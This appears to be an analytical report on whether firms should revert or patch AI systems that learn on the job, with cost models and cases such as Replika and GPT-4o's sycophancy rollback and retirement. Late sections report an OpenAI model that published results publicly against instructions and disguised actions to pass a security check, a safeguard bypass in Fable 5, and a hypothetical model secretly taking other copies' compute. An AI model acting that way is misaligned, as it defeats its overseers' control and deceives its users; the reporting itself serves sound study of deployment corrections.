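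### Learning and forgetting in factories

The longest records of learning on the job come from manufacturing. In 1936, T. P. Wright noticed that each aircraft of a given type took less labour to build than the ones before it. Economists usually write this as L = A·E^θ, where L is the labour for one unit, A is a constant, E is experience, measured by the number of units already built, and θ is a negative number. Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt the "20 percent learning curve", in which every doubling of past output cuts the labour per unit by a fifth.

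This curve lies between the two in the example. The gains never stop, but each doubling of experience takes longer than the last. If the insurer's assistant followed this curve and the insurer reverted it to day zero after a year, the restored copy would have 12 months of experience a year later. The abandoned version would have had 24, which is one doubling more, so the restored copy would still need 25% more work per claim than the abandoned version. Two years after that, it would need about 10% more.

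Wright's formula treats an aircraft built ten years ago as equal to one built last month. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, dropped this assumption when they studied American shipbuilding in the Second World War. They let experience fade at a constant monthly rate:

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1),

where q is the month's output and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, nothing fades and the formula is the same as Wright's. The data from several organisations fitted a lower value. Argote and colleagues concluded that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly, and that a count of past output greatly overstates how much of it remains.

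*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) applied the same equation to a civil aircraft, the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed supplied the hours of labour that went into each of the 250 TriStars it built between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th aircraft, in the fifth year, the labour per aircraft had fallen to about a sixth of what the first one needed, but it then rose again. Demand for airliners was volatile, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year.

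Benkard tried several other explanations for the rise, including a strike in 1977, economies of scale and the difficulty of speeding up production. None of them fitted well. Allowing experience to fade added only one parameter and cut the sum of squared errors, a measure of what a model leaves unexplained, from 12.9 to 2.9. He estimated δ at 0.96 a month, which means 61% of experience remains after a year. He thought staff turnover was a large part of the reason. Under Lockheed's contract with the machinists' union, workers could claim posts by seniority, so filling a single opening could move as many as ten people into new jobs.

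Fading makes learning level off even when nothing else does. With steady output and a loss of 4% a month, a factory can never have more than 25 months' worth of experience, because at that point it forgets as much each month as it learns. In the insurer's example, if 4% of the accumulated gain faded every month, reverting after a year of otherwise unlimited learning would cost €1.51 million over the next two years instead of €2.88 million, because the insurer would have lost part of that learning anyway.

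The size of the effect is disputed. Benkard found slower forgetting than either Argote and colleagues or Darr, Argote and Epple had. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) used weekly figures collected over a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania. In these stores, too, costs fell as the staff gained experience. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson re-examined the wartime shipbuilding programme using new data from the US National Archives and found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had reported.

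An earlier paper on the same ships, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997), also casts doubt on the learning. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose impressively, but much of the rise coincided with more equipment per worker and with ships more likely to develop fractures that endangered their crews. The insurer could similarly overestimate what it would lose by reverting if it calculates G from the number of closed files, which includes those that closed because claimants gave up.

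The rates from factories do not apply directly to AI systems. Lockheed lost experience when workers left or changed jobs, whereas an assistant's notes remain. But an assistant's learning still loses value when new training overwrites old skills, or when lessons go out of date because prices, policies or software change. The comparison does suggest that it is unsafe to assume steady, unlimited gains by default, because even organisations that keep producing the same thing lose part of what they have learned.

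### The learning curves of AI agents

Direct measurements on AI agents are recent and cover much shorter periods than a year of office work. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, published in July 2026, follows agents through long runs on realistic tasks that give them feedback. Their average performance across tasks fitted a log-sigmoid curve, which eventually flattens, almost exactly (R² = 0.998). This supports the first curve in the example more than the unlimited one. But an agent working on one task will run out of things to learn sooner than one in a claims department, where new kinds of cases keep arriving.

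ByteDance Seed also found that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months from one generation of models to the next. If this held for claims handling, an assistant built on a newer model would have a smaller τ, and the loss from starting it again would shrink in proportion. However, the rate at which claims arrive limits how quickly the assistant can learn. It cannot learn about winter storm damage before the winter unless the insurer has records of earlier winters for it to study.

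Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found a much flatter curve in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Its researchers had leading models repeatedly play part of Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play that part and may need dozens of attempts to master the game. The models showed no improvement over 30 attempts and stayed far below expert players. Reverting a system like this would remove nothing of value, because G is close to zero.

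GPT-6 Astra has since played much better. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. High scores alone do not prove that the model improved from game to game. However it was made, a discovery like this can be written in one sentence. If an assistant's gains come from a few such discoveries, its owner can write them down and give them to the restored copy, so that it does not have to relearn them.

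Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* finds more improvement. It measures whether 12 systems do better on later tasks in a series because of what they met in earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average gain of 0.241 on the benchmark's own scale when it kept its experience in its working text. It had the same gain inside Claude Code, but at a higher cost. The results range from no learning to a clear gain, depending on the model, the task and the feedback, so an insurer could not reliably take its G and τ from any one of them.

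### When a better model makes the learning obsolete

There is a serious objection to the idea that reversion cost builds up over years. Even if an assistant learns a great deal, a better model may arrive before the insurer has to decide whether to revert. The insurer would then replace the assistant, and whatever the insurer had learned about working with the old model would lose its value.

New models arrive quickly. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index and, in July 2026, calculated how long each model had led it. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 leaders, up to June 2026, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for more than 98 days. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On another index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon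 in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

A single model upgrade can improve an agent more than experience does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming benchmark, against 56.3% for Fable 5.1. IBM's agent gained about five points from its memory. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but a firm may well gain more from the next model than from months of its assistant's experience.

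The insurer's figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that it changes models every T months and each change wipes out everything the assistant has learned. At age a, the learning would be useful for only another T − a months, so the loss from reverting to day zero is

Gτ(1 − e^(−a/τ))(1 − e^(−(T−a)/τ)).

The cost of reverting is highest halfway between two changes. With a change every seven weeks, it never exceeds about €9,500, which is low enough that nobody would hesitate long to revert. With a change once a year, it peaks at €240,000.

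But the insurer would lose a lot by changing models so often. With a fresh start every seven weeks, on-the-job learning would be worth only about €12,300 a month on average, whereas with an assistant left in place its value would approach €100,000 a month. Each new model would have to be worth almost €88,000 a month more than the old one to make up the difference. A firm whose assistant has learned a lot therefore has a reason to skip new models, and the more the assistant has learned, the larger the improvement the firm should require before switching.

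The seven-week figure also measures turnover at the top of a ranking, not how often firms change models. Epoch AI counts a new leader whenever the top estimated score rises, even if the rise is within the margin of error, and says that some leads would last longer if only clear differences counted. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the gains between leaders have become smaller as well as more frequent. Staying with one supplier does not slow the pace of new models much, however. In Epoch AI's data, four successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, came out 73, 70 and 42 days apart. The insurer could have changed models three times in about six months, but it did not have to.

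Some of what the assistant has learned can also survive a change of model, since notes about repair firms remain true whichever model reads them. Instructions on how to do the work are less certain to stay useful. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's advice that prompts and skills written for its earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, and that users should consider removing them if the new model does better without them. A rule that told the old assistant to check each estimate in six steps may only slow down its successor.

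Benkard estimated the size of such a partial transfer in aircraft production. In 1978, Lockheed began building a shorter version of the L-1011 in the same plants as the other versions. Although the aircraft were similar, he estimated that only about 70% of the production tasks were common to both, and he treated this as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft. For an AI assistant, the share that carries over could be higher if its lessons are mostly facts in a file, or close to zero if they are all in its weights.

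The objection is therefore strongest for learning in the weights, because frequent model changes would keep that learning from accumulating. If the insurer carries its notes from each model to the next, the cost of reverting can keep growing through several changes. The habit of asking some districts for more documents can also move to the new model in those notes, and the last good copy of the notes will still be the one from April.

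## When does it pay to patch instead, and for whom?

Once the insurer knows what it would lose by reverting to an earlier copy, it has to compare that loss with the cost of keeping the current version and trying to patch it. A patch is often cheap to make, but it may not work, and a fault that survives the patch keeps doing harm.

### The decision rule

Let R be the reversion cost, P the cost of the patch, p the probability that the patch fails, and H the harm that follows if it does. Reverting is the cheaper course when

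R < P + pH.

The rule leaves out harm the fault has already done, because neither reverting nor patching undoes it. The rule also assumes that reverting removes the fault for good. For the insurer, this is true only if managers stop judging the assistant by how quickly it closes files. Otherwise the restored copy will probably learn the same habit again.

Suppose a patch costs €20,000, works 70% of the time and leaves €1 million of harm when it fails. Its expected cost is €20,000 + 0.3 × €1,000,000 = €320,000. If the only sound copy is from the assistant's first day, the loss from reverting, calculated with the previous section's formula, reaches €320,000 after about 4.6 months. Reverting is cheaper than patching only until then.

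This calculation counts the harm to everyone. Suppose half of that harm falls on outsiders, here claimants who give up on valid claims, and the insurer ignores that half. The insurer's expected cost of patching is then only €170,000, so it prefers to patch from about 2.0 months. Between 2.0 and 4.6 months, it patches even though reverting would cost less overall. At three months, for example, reverting would cost €236,000, so patching saves the insurer €66,000 in expectation but leaves claimants with an expected loss of €150,000.

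The insurer in the running example is in the same position in December. Reverting to its sound copy from April would cost €227,000, which is more than the €170,000 the insurer counts for patching but less than the €320,000 that patching costs everyone together. If the auditor had found the habit before late September, the insurer would have chosen to revert. For everyone together, reverting remains cheaper than patching however long the fault goes unnoticed, because it can never cost more than about €308,000.

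On the same figures, patching in December is worthwhile for everyone combined only if the patch works at least 79% of the time, but the insurer will choose it if it works at least 59% of the time. A firm that ignores harm to outsiders will therefore accept a worse patch and has less reason to pay to test it.

### What each party gains and loses

The client firm, here the insurer, bears most of the burden of reverting, through slower work and retraining. In return, it gets a system without the fault and avoids later complaints, fines and repairs. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, describes different risks for a developer, such as the assistant's supplier, that withdraws a model. Its clients' products may stop working, which damages its reputation. It loses income during the outage, and some clients may move to a competitor for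 good. It may also break its service contracts if they don't clearly allow the withdrawal. A developer that has guaranteed minimum uptime can even come under pressure to put a dangerous model back into service, so the framework recommends writing exceptions for such emergencies into contracts.

One of the framework's remedies for these losses is to give clients an earlier model to work with. This makes reverting attractive to a developer whose alternative is a complete shutdown, but less so when the alternative is a patch that clients will hardly notice.

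Reverting takes away the version that individual users have arranged their work around. *The Cost of Reversal*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, gives the example of people who have let an assistant draft their emails for three months and find it hard to start one without it. The essay argues that the switch for turning off such a feature becomes "operationally available and politically unusable". This is a judgement from practice, without measurements, and the essay is mainly about removing features altogether. An adjuster who gets the April assistant back still has an assistant, so the complaints would probably be milder. Users gain from a reversion when the fault hurts them too, as it did when Composer kept putting off edits that programmers had asked for.

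Among third parties, claimants in the affected districts gain from a reversion because the assistant stops asking them for extra documents, but other claimants lose a little because their files take longer. The example leaves out this delay, which would raise the total cost of reverting. The claimants who would gain cannot easily argue for a reversion, because most of them have no way to compare their treatment with anyone else's.

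A regulator may order reversions too readily, because it gets back a system that evaluators have already tested while the insurer pays for the lost learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that a careless shutdown could seriously disrupt users, clients and the services that depend on a model. Reverting is milder, but a regulator would have to consider the same danger before ordering a hospital or a payment system to take its AI back eight months. The regulator also depends on firms to report faults, and they may report fewer if every report leads to an order to revert.

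### Rivals who keep what they have learned

The insurer loses more by reverting if its competitors keep their experienced assistants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms will face intense pressure to hand decisions to AI systems as these become more capable. A company that insists on strict human oversight would probably fall behind companies that give up more control, and might eventually go out of business. The paper expects states to face similar pressure, and therefore doubts that governments would reliably restrain the economy.

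Their argument is about delegating work to AI. Applying it to reversion is a natural inference, because an insurer that gives up eight months of learning also accepts worse performance for the sake of control. The pressure may be weaker here. If learning levels off, a firm that reverts once will catch up with its rivals, whereas a firm that keeps humans in charge of every decision remains at a disadvantage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. With such progress, a firm would also lose less by reverting, because its assistant's learning would become obsolete sooner.

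*Deployment Corrections* argues that a cautious developer who withdraws a model loses money and reputation, while less cautious competitors benefit, at least until one of them has a serious incident. Developers may also doubt that withdrawing a model will achieve much if openly available models will soon have the same dangerous abilities.

Competition can lead a firm to patch even if it pays for all the harm. If the insurer would lose €100,000 in profit to its rivals while the April copy caught up, reverting would cost it €327,000, slightly more than the full expected cost of the patch. But if the rivals serve those customers equally well, they gain the €100,000 that the insurer loses, and the total cost of reverting is still €227,000. Making the insurer liable for every claimant's loss would therefore not change its decision. Requiring all insurers to revert when they find such a fault would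 help more, because rivals with the same fault could not profit from keeping it.

### A certain loss against a possible one

The manager who has to decide also sees the two sides of the rule differently, because reverting slows work at once, while the harm from a failed patch may appear only after that manager has moved to another job.

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) draws on experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people give losses more weight than equal gains and tend to take risks to avoid a loss. Reverting in December means losing €227,000 for certain, while patching carries a 70% chance of losing €20,000 and a 30% chance of losing €1.02 million. Patching loses more on average, but a manager who dislikes a certain loss might choose it even if the insurer had to pay for all the harm.

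Uncertainty about when the fault began further weakens the case for reverting. The insurer's tests found no sign of the habit in the April copy, but they may have missed an early form of it. If the habit was already there, the insurer would pay to revert and the harm would continue. With these figures, a chance of just over 9% that the April copy is faulty is enough to make patching cheaper when everyone's costs are added together. Reverting to the first day would be safer but would cost €519,000.

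*Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical incident where this doubt matters. A model secretly intercepts requests sent to other copies of itself to use their computing power. The developer shuts it down but does not replace it with an earlier model until it has checked whether the earlier ones could do the same. Until then, reverting is not a safe alternative. Better tests of old copies can reduce the doubt, and they would often be worth paying for before the insurer makes any decision.

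### Status quo bias

People also tend to keep what they already have, even when switching takes no money or effort. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested this with 486 students, who answered questions about investments, budgets, jobs and similar choices. One version of a question presented all the options as new, while the others described one of the same options as the current arrangement. Students chose an option more often when it was described as current. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers calculated that a candidate who would win half the votes in an open two-way election would win 59% as the incumbent. Other researchers later repeated four of the problems and found strong support for the bias in three.

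Harvard employees showed a similar pattern in a decision with real consequences, their choice of health plan. Only 3.8% of those enrolled in a plan changed plans between 1985 and 1986, and 3.6% did so a year later. They probably weren't staying just because their old plans suited them best, since only 9.8% of new enrolees in 1986 chose the established Blue Cross Blue Shield plan, while 31% of other employees still had it. The gap remained among people of similar ages.

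Some of this reluctance is rational. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that changing can be costly, that an unfamiliar option is risky, and that analysing a decision again takes effort. The insurer has already counted such costs in R. Any reluctance beyond those costs is bias, and the experiments show that it exists, because people were reluctant to change even though most of the hypothetical choices involved no cost of changing.

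The bias favours patching because a patch seems to leave the current system in place, even when it changes the system's behaviour a great deal. In the experiments, the bias grew with the number of options, so it may be larger for the insurer, which has a saved copy for every month, than for a voter choosing between two candidates. It was weaker when people had a strong preference, so it should matter less when a fault is plainly serious. To reduce the bias, the insurer could give managers the expected costs and harms of the two systems, then ask them to choose one without telling them which is in use.

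### What pushes firms towards reverting

Liability makes a firm count harm that it would otherwise ignore. In the December example, without the extra loss to rivals, the insurer would revert if it expected to pay for at least 38% of the harm to claimants. It would still patch if only one in five affected claimants sued and won full compensation.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts will consider a product's ability to keep learning after deployment when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by arguing that a defect arose after the sale, but according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026),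 the directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A developer that knows about a learned fault and does nothing therefore runs a greater risk than before. Either reverting or patching could remove the defect, so the rule does not favour reverting over patching.

The directive would also do little for the insurer's claimants, who have mainly lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses caused by its own agent with the client. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the insurer could not use it to recover its own losses from the developer. Claimants may still be able to sue the insurer under national law for breach of contract or on other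 grounds, because the directive leaves those grounds in place.

Such cases can be hard to win. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, writes that under traditional law, proving that an AI malfunctioned and who is responsible takes a complex analysis of each case. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill such gaps, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing liability rules back.

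The new rules could discourage repairs to older systems. They cover products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under them. A developer could therefore take on new liability by patching an old system. Whether restoring an earlier version would have the same effect may depend on how courts interpret "substantial modification".

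Concern for its reputation can lead a firm either to patch or to revert. Clients may blame a developer for taking away a system they rely on, but an insurer could lose far more than €227,000 if a newspaper reported that it had knowingly kept a discriminatory assistant. The threat of such a report deters a firm only if someone outside it is likely to find out.

If an insurance policy pays for harm to outsiders and the premium doesn't depend on how the firm handles faults, the firm has less reason to prevent that harm. *Deployment Corrections* suggests a different kind of cover, modelled on the clubs in which shipowners share large losses. AI companies would pay into a pool that covered some of the cost when one of them had to withdraw a model. A payment of just over €57,000, about a quarter of the reversion cost, would be enough to make the insurer in the December example revert. The pool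 would need rules to stop companies from claiming for withdrawals they would have made anyway or from relying on the others' contributions.

Some faults are so serious that a firm would revert without any of these incentives. In the example, learning levels off, so going back to the first day never costs more than €600,000. If a failed patch would do more than about €3.9 million of harm, the insurer would therefore revert at any age, even if it counted only half of that harm. There is no such limit if learning never levels off. *Deployment Corrections* recommends an extremely high bar for returning models to service after they have shown they can cause a catastrophe, and suggests retiring them if no reliable fix exists.

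### When patching is the right choice

Patching is often the right choice for everyone. Many faults, such as misformatted dates, are too minor to justify losing months of learning. Patching also makes sense when an alarm may be false. If the auditor's finding has only an even chance of being genuine, the expected cost of patching falls to €170,000, even when the insurer counts all the harm, while reverting still costs €227,000. *Deployment Corrections* recommends mild measures when the evidence is weak and stronger ones, such as a shutdown, only when there is more evidence.

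Learning on the job may itself make patching easier. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could quickly retrain an agent when it behaves badly in a new situation, and that this could be more robust than adding another instruction. But its authors are unsure whether methods that teach an agent new skills will work equally well for correcting its values. If they do, p will fall as systems get better at learning, and reverting will make sense less often.

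The insurer can also combine a patch with a temporary restriction. It could have staff ask for documents instead of the assistant while engineers test the patch. This protects claimants at once and keeps the rest of the learning in use. But if the insurer later decides to go back to April, three more months of learning would add about €32,000 to the cost.

A patch is convenient only for the insurer if the insurer would reject it after counting the claimants' losses in full and leaving out profits that would just move to its rivals. By that measure, the insurer would reject the December patch but accept one that worked 90% of the time, because that patch's expected cost to everyone would be €120,000.

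Passing the test does not settle every case, because the calculation counts €150,000 of expected harm to claimants the same as €150,000 of lost productivity. The insurer could pass while still treating some districts worse, if the savings were large enough. Many people would reject that trade, and where the treatment is unlawful discrimination, the insurer may not legally make it. It would then have to stop the practice first, restricting or suspending the assistant if necessary, and could compare costs only among remedies that stop it.

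## What happened when companies reverted or withdrew AI models?

The insurer's dilemma is hypothetical, but several AI companies have had to decide whether to roll back, withdraw or restore a real system. Most of these cases involve frozen models, which learned little or nothing on the job. They therefore show how users and firms react to losing a familiar system, not how they react when a system loses what it has learned. Most of the learning was done by people, who had worked out how to use a particular model or had become attached to it.

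### Replika's change of character

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion to talk to. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Paying subscribers could engage in erotic role-play with it.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that it exposed minors to sexually inappropriate content. Luka, which makes Replika, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had previously taken part in erotic role-play now answered, "let's change the subject".

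De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika's Reddit forums in January and February 2023. Before the change, the forums had 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, they had 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. The share of posts that mentioned refunds rose from 0.1% to 3.3%, and the share that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty were about changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it altogether. The forums did not become more negative in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different update in June 2023.

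On 24 March, about seven weeks after the removal, Luka let only users who had signed up before February return to their original companions, including the role-play. The cut-off suggests that Luka thought people who had known the old version had lost the most, although some of them had also paid for the feature it removed.

Replika's users wanted the company to revert. Removing the role-play was closer to a patch, because it changed one behaviour of the current system to fix a problem a regulator had found. A patch can therefore meet as much resistance as a reversion if people notice it and dislike the result. The insurer's managers, for example, might object to a patch that makes the assistant close files more slowly.

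De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the option of going back softens such a loss. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate, out of 100, how much they would mourn the original companion. When the update made the companion cold towards them, the average was 50.6, or 39.0 if they could return to the old version. When the companion had not changed, offering this option raised the average from 8.5 to 16.2, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. In another experiment, participants imagined a companion that had become better at understanding language. They agreed that it had improved, but mourned the original slightly more than people whose companion had stayed the same (21.4 versus 13.9). Because the updates were imagined, the results are better evidence of which changes people expect to dislike than of what they would do.

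### An update that lasted four days

The clearest case of a reversion involves GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out an update to it over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the harm quickly. To remove the fault itself, it began restoring the previous version for all users on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

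OpenAI also reverted before it fully understood the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, had combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The fault in the insurer's assistant has a similar origin, although OpenAI's model learned its habit in training before release, not during use. Patching the model properly would have required engineers to separate the effects of these changes, while restoring the old version required only a saved copy.

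OpenAI got little warning from users' preferences. In a trial before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but hardly any of them had used the update long enough to build habits around it.

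If the argument is right, a firm that finds a fault early will behave this way. But this was an easy case, because the update had few advantages once people had noticed the flattery, and reverting it barely disrupted their work.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users the same day. During the launch presentation, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any other model in a comparison that leaves out the original one.

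Users protested within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reports his admission that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. He announced the model's return the following Tuesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). All paying subscribers could then choose GPT-4o from the ordinary menu, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before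 any future removal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described depending on the model, mostly for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. People who used it for work had learned its quirks, refined their instructions and built procedures around its answers. One creative professional wrote that losing it without notice was a serious blow to the business. An adjuster suffers the same kind of loss when the insurer's assistant changes, and the loss can be large even though the model itself has learned nothing.

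The way OpenAI removed the model mattered too. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Lai found no clear difference in expressions of grief. These are associations among people who chose to post, and the posts came from only 381 accounts, but they suggest that some of the anger was about OpenAI forcing the change. A company might meet less resistance if it let users switch when they were ready. The insurer has less room to do this because it cannot let adjusters keep using an assistant that treats some claimants unfairly.

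### Six more months, then retirement

OpenAI only partly restored GPT-4o. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. It had earlier listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the timing, the rerouting worked as a patch, because GPT-4o stayed in service but no longer handled some of the conversations that worried the company most. Many users also objected to the rerouting. In Wu's collection of #keep4o posts, 4,540 were mainly about rerouting and other changes to how the model behaved.

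On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its conversational style. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The August protest had kept the model in ChatGPT for another 190 days.

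By the time OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, far fewer people depended on the model than when it was the default, though those who still used it were probably the most attached. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* quotes the company's statement that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. It may also represent many people, since 0.1% of 100 million daily users, for example, would be 100,000.

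Business customers could use GPT-4o a little longer, until 3 April, within Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* now offers organisations temporary access to some older models if their workflows rely on them. OpenAI has also given longer notice of some later retirements, and its *Model Release Notes* of May 2026 set a period of 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5. Notice periods make withdrawal less disruptive because people can adapt while they still have the old model. They are of little use when a company withdraws a system because it does harm every day it stays in service.

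### What GPT-4o's users said they were losing

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them by theme. Of the posts that had enough content to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing the changes. Each could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
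| Trust and emotional continuity | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

The last category comes closest to on-the-job learning, because it includes memory and ways of working together that had developed over time. It also includes ordinary help with work or study, so the share of posts about accumulated knowledge may be below 11.4%. Nearly two-thirds of the posts in this category also mentioned trust or emotional continuity. People who had lost months of shared work may have described the loss in emotional terms, so the categories may understate the practical loss.

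Researchers disagree about what the protest meant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading it as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement that a capability had disappeared. Wu argues that it was more than a liking for one model, since many users gave reasons about replacements, rights or how OpenAI had made its decision. Each explanation could fit different people. Either way, a company has to deal with cancelled subscriptions and public anger, but only a practical loss would justify keeping a faulty system on the grounds that it does better work.

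*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing style and that some users had become attached to it. The quality that made the developer uneasy may thus have been part of what users wanted to keep, whereas the argument about reversion usually treats the fault and the useful learning as separate things stored together. At the insurer, too, managers who wanted files closed quickly saw the habit of asking some claimants for more documents as good performance.

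### Models that companies paused or suspended in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with a model that only a limited group inside the company was using. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and its persistence led it to look for ways around restrictions. In one case, it published results on a public website although its user had told it to post them only internally. In another, it disguised part of what it was doing to get past a security check.

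OpenAI paused all internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that examines all of the model's work on a task and can stop it. When engineers replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and reported seeing no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

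This fits the prediction that firms patch systems they value, but this model's value did not come from on-the-job learning. The model could do things its predecessors could not, and OpenAI would have lost those abilities by reverting, even if nobody had used the new model for long. A firm can therefore be reluctant to revert even on the first day if the new version is much better.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access to both models for everyone. Its other models remained available, and for customers the result was much like a reversion to the previous version.

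The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic complied but disagreed that a narrow weakness justified recalling a model that it said hundreds of millions of people used. It also pointed out that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. *Deployment Corrections* had anticipated this argument, that withdrawing a model achieves little when people can get the same abilities elsewhere.

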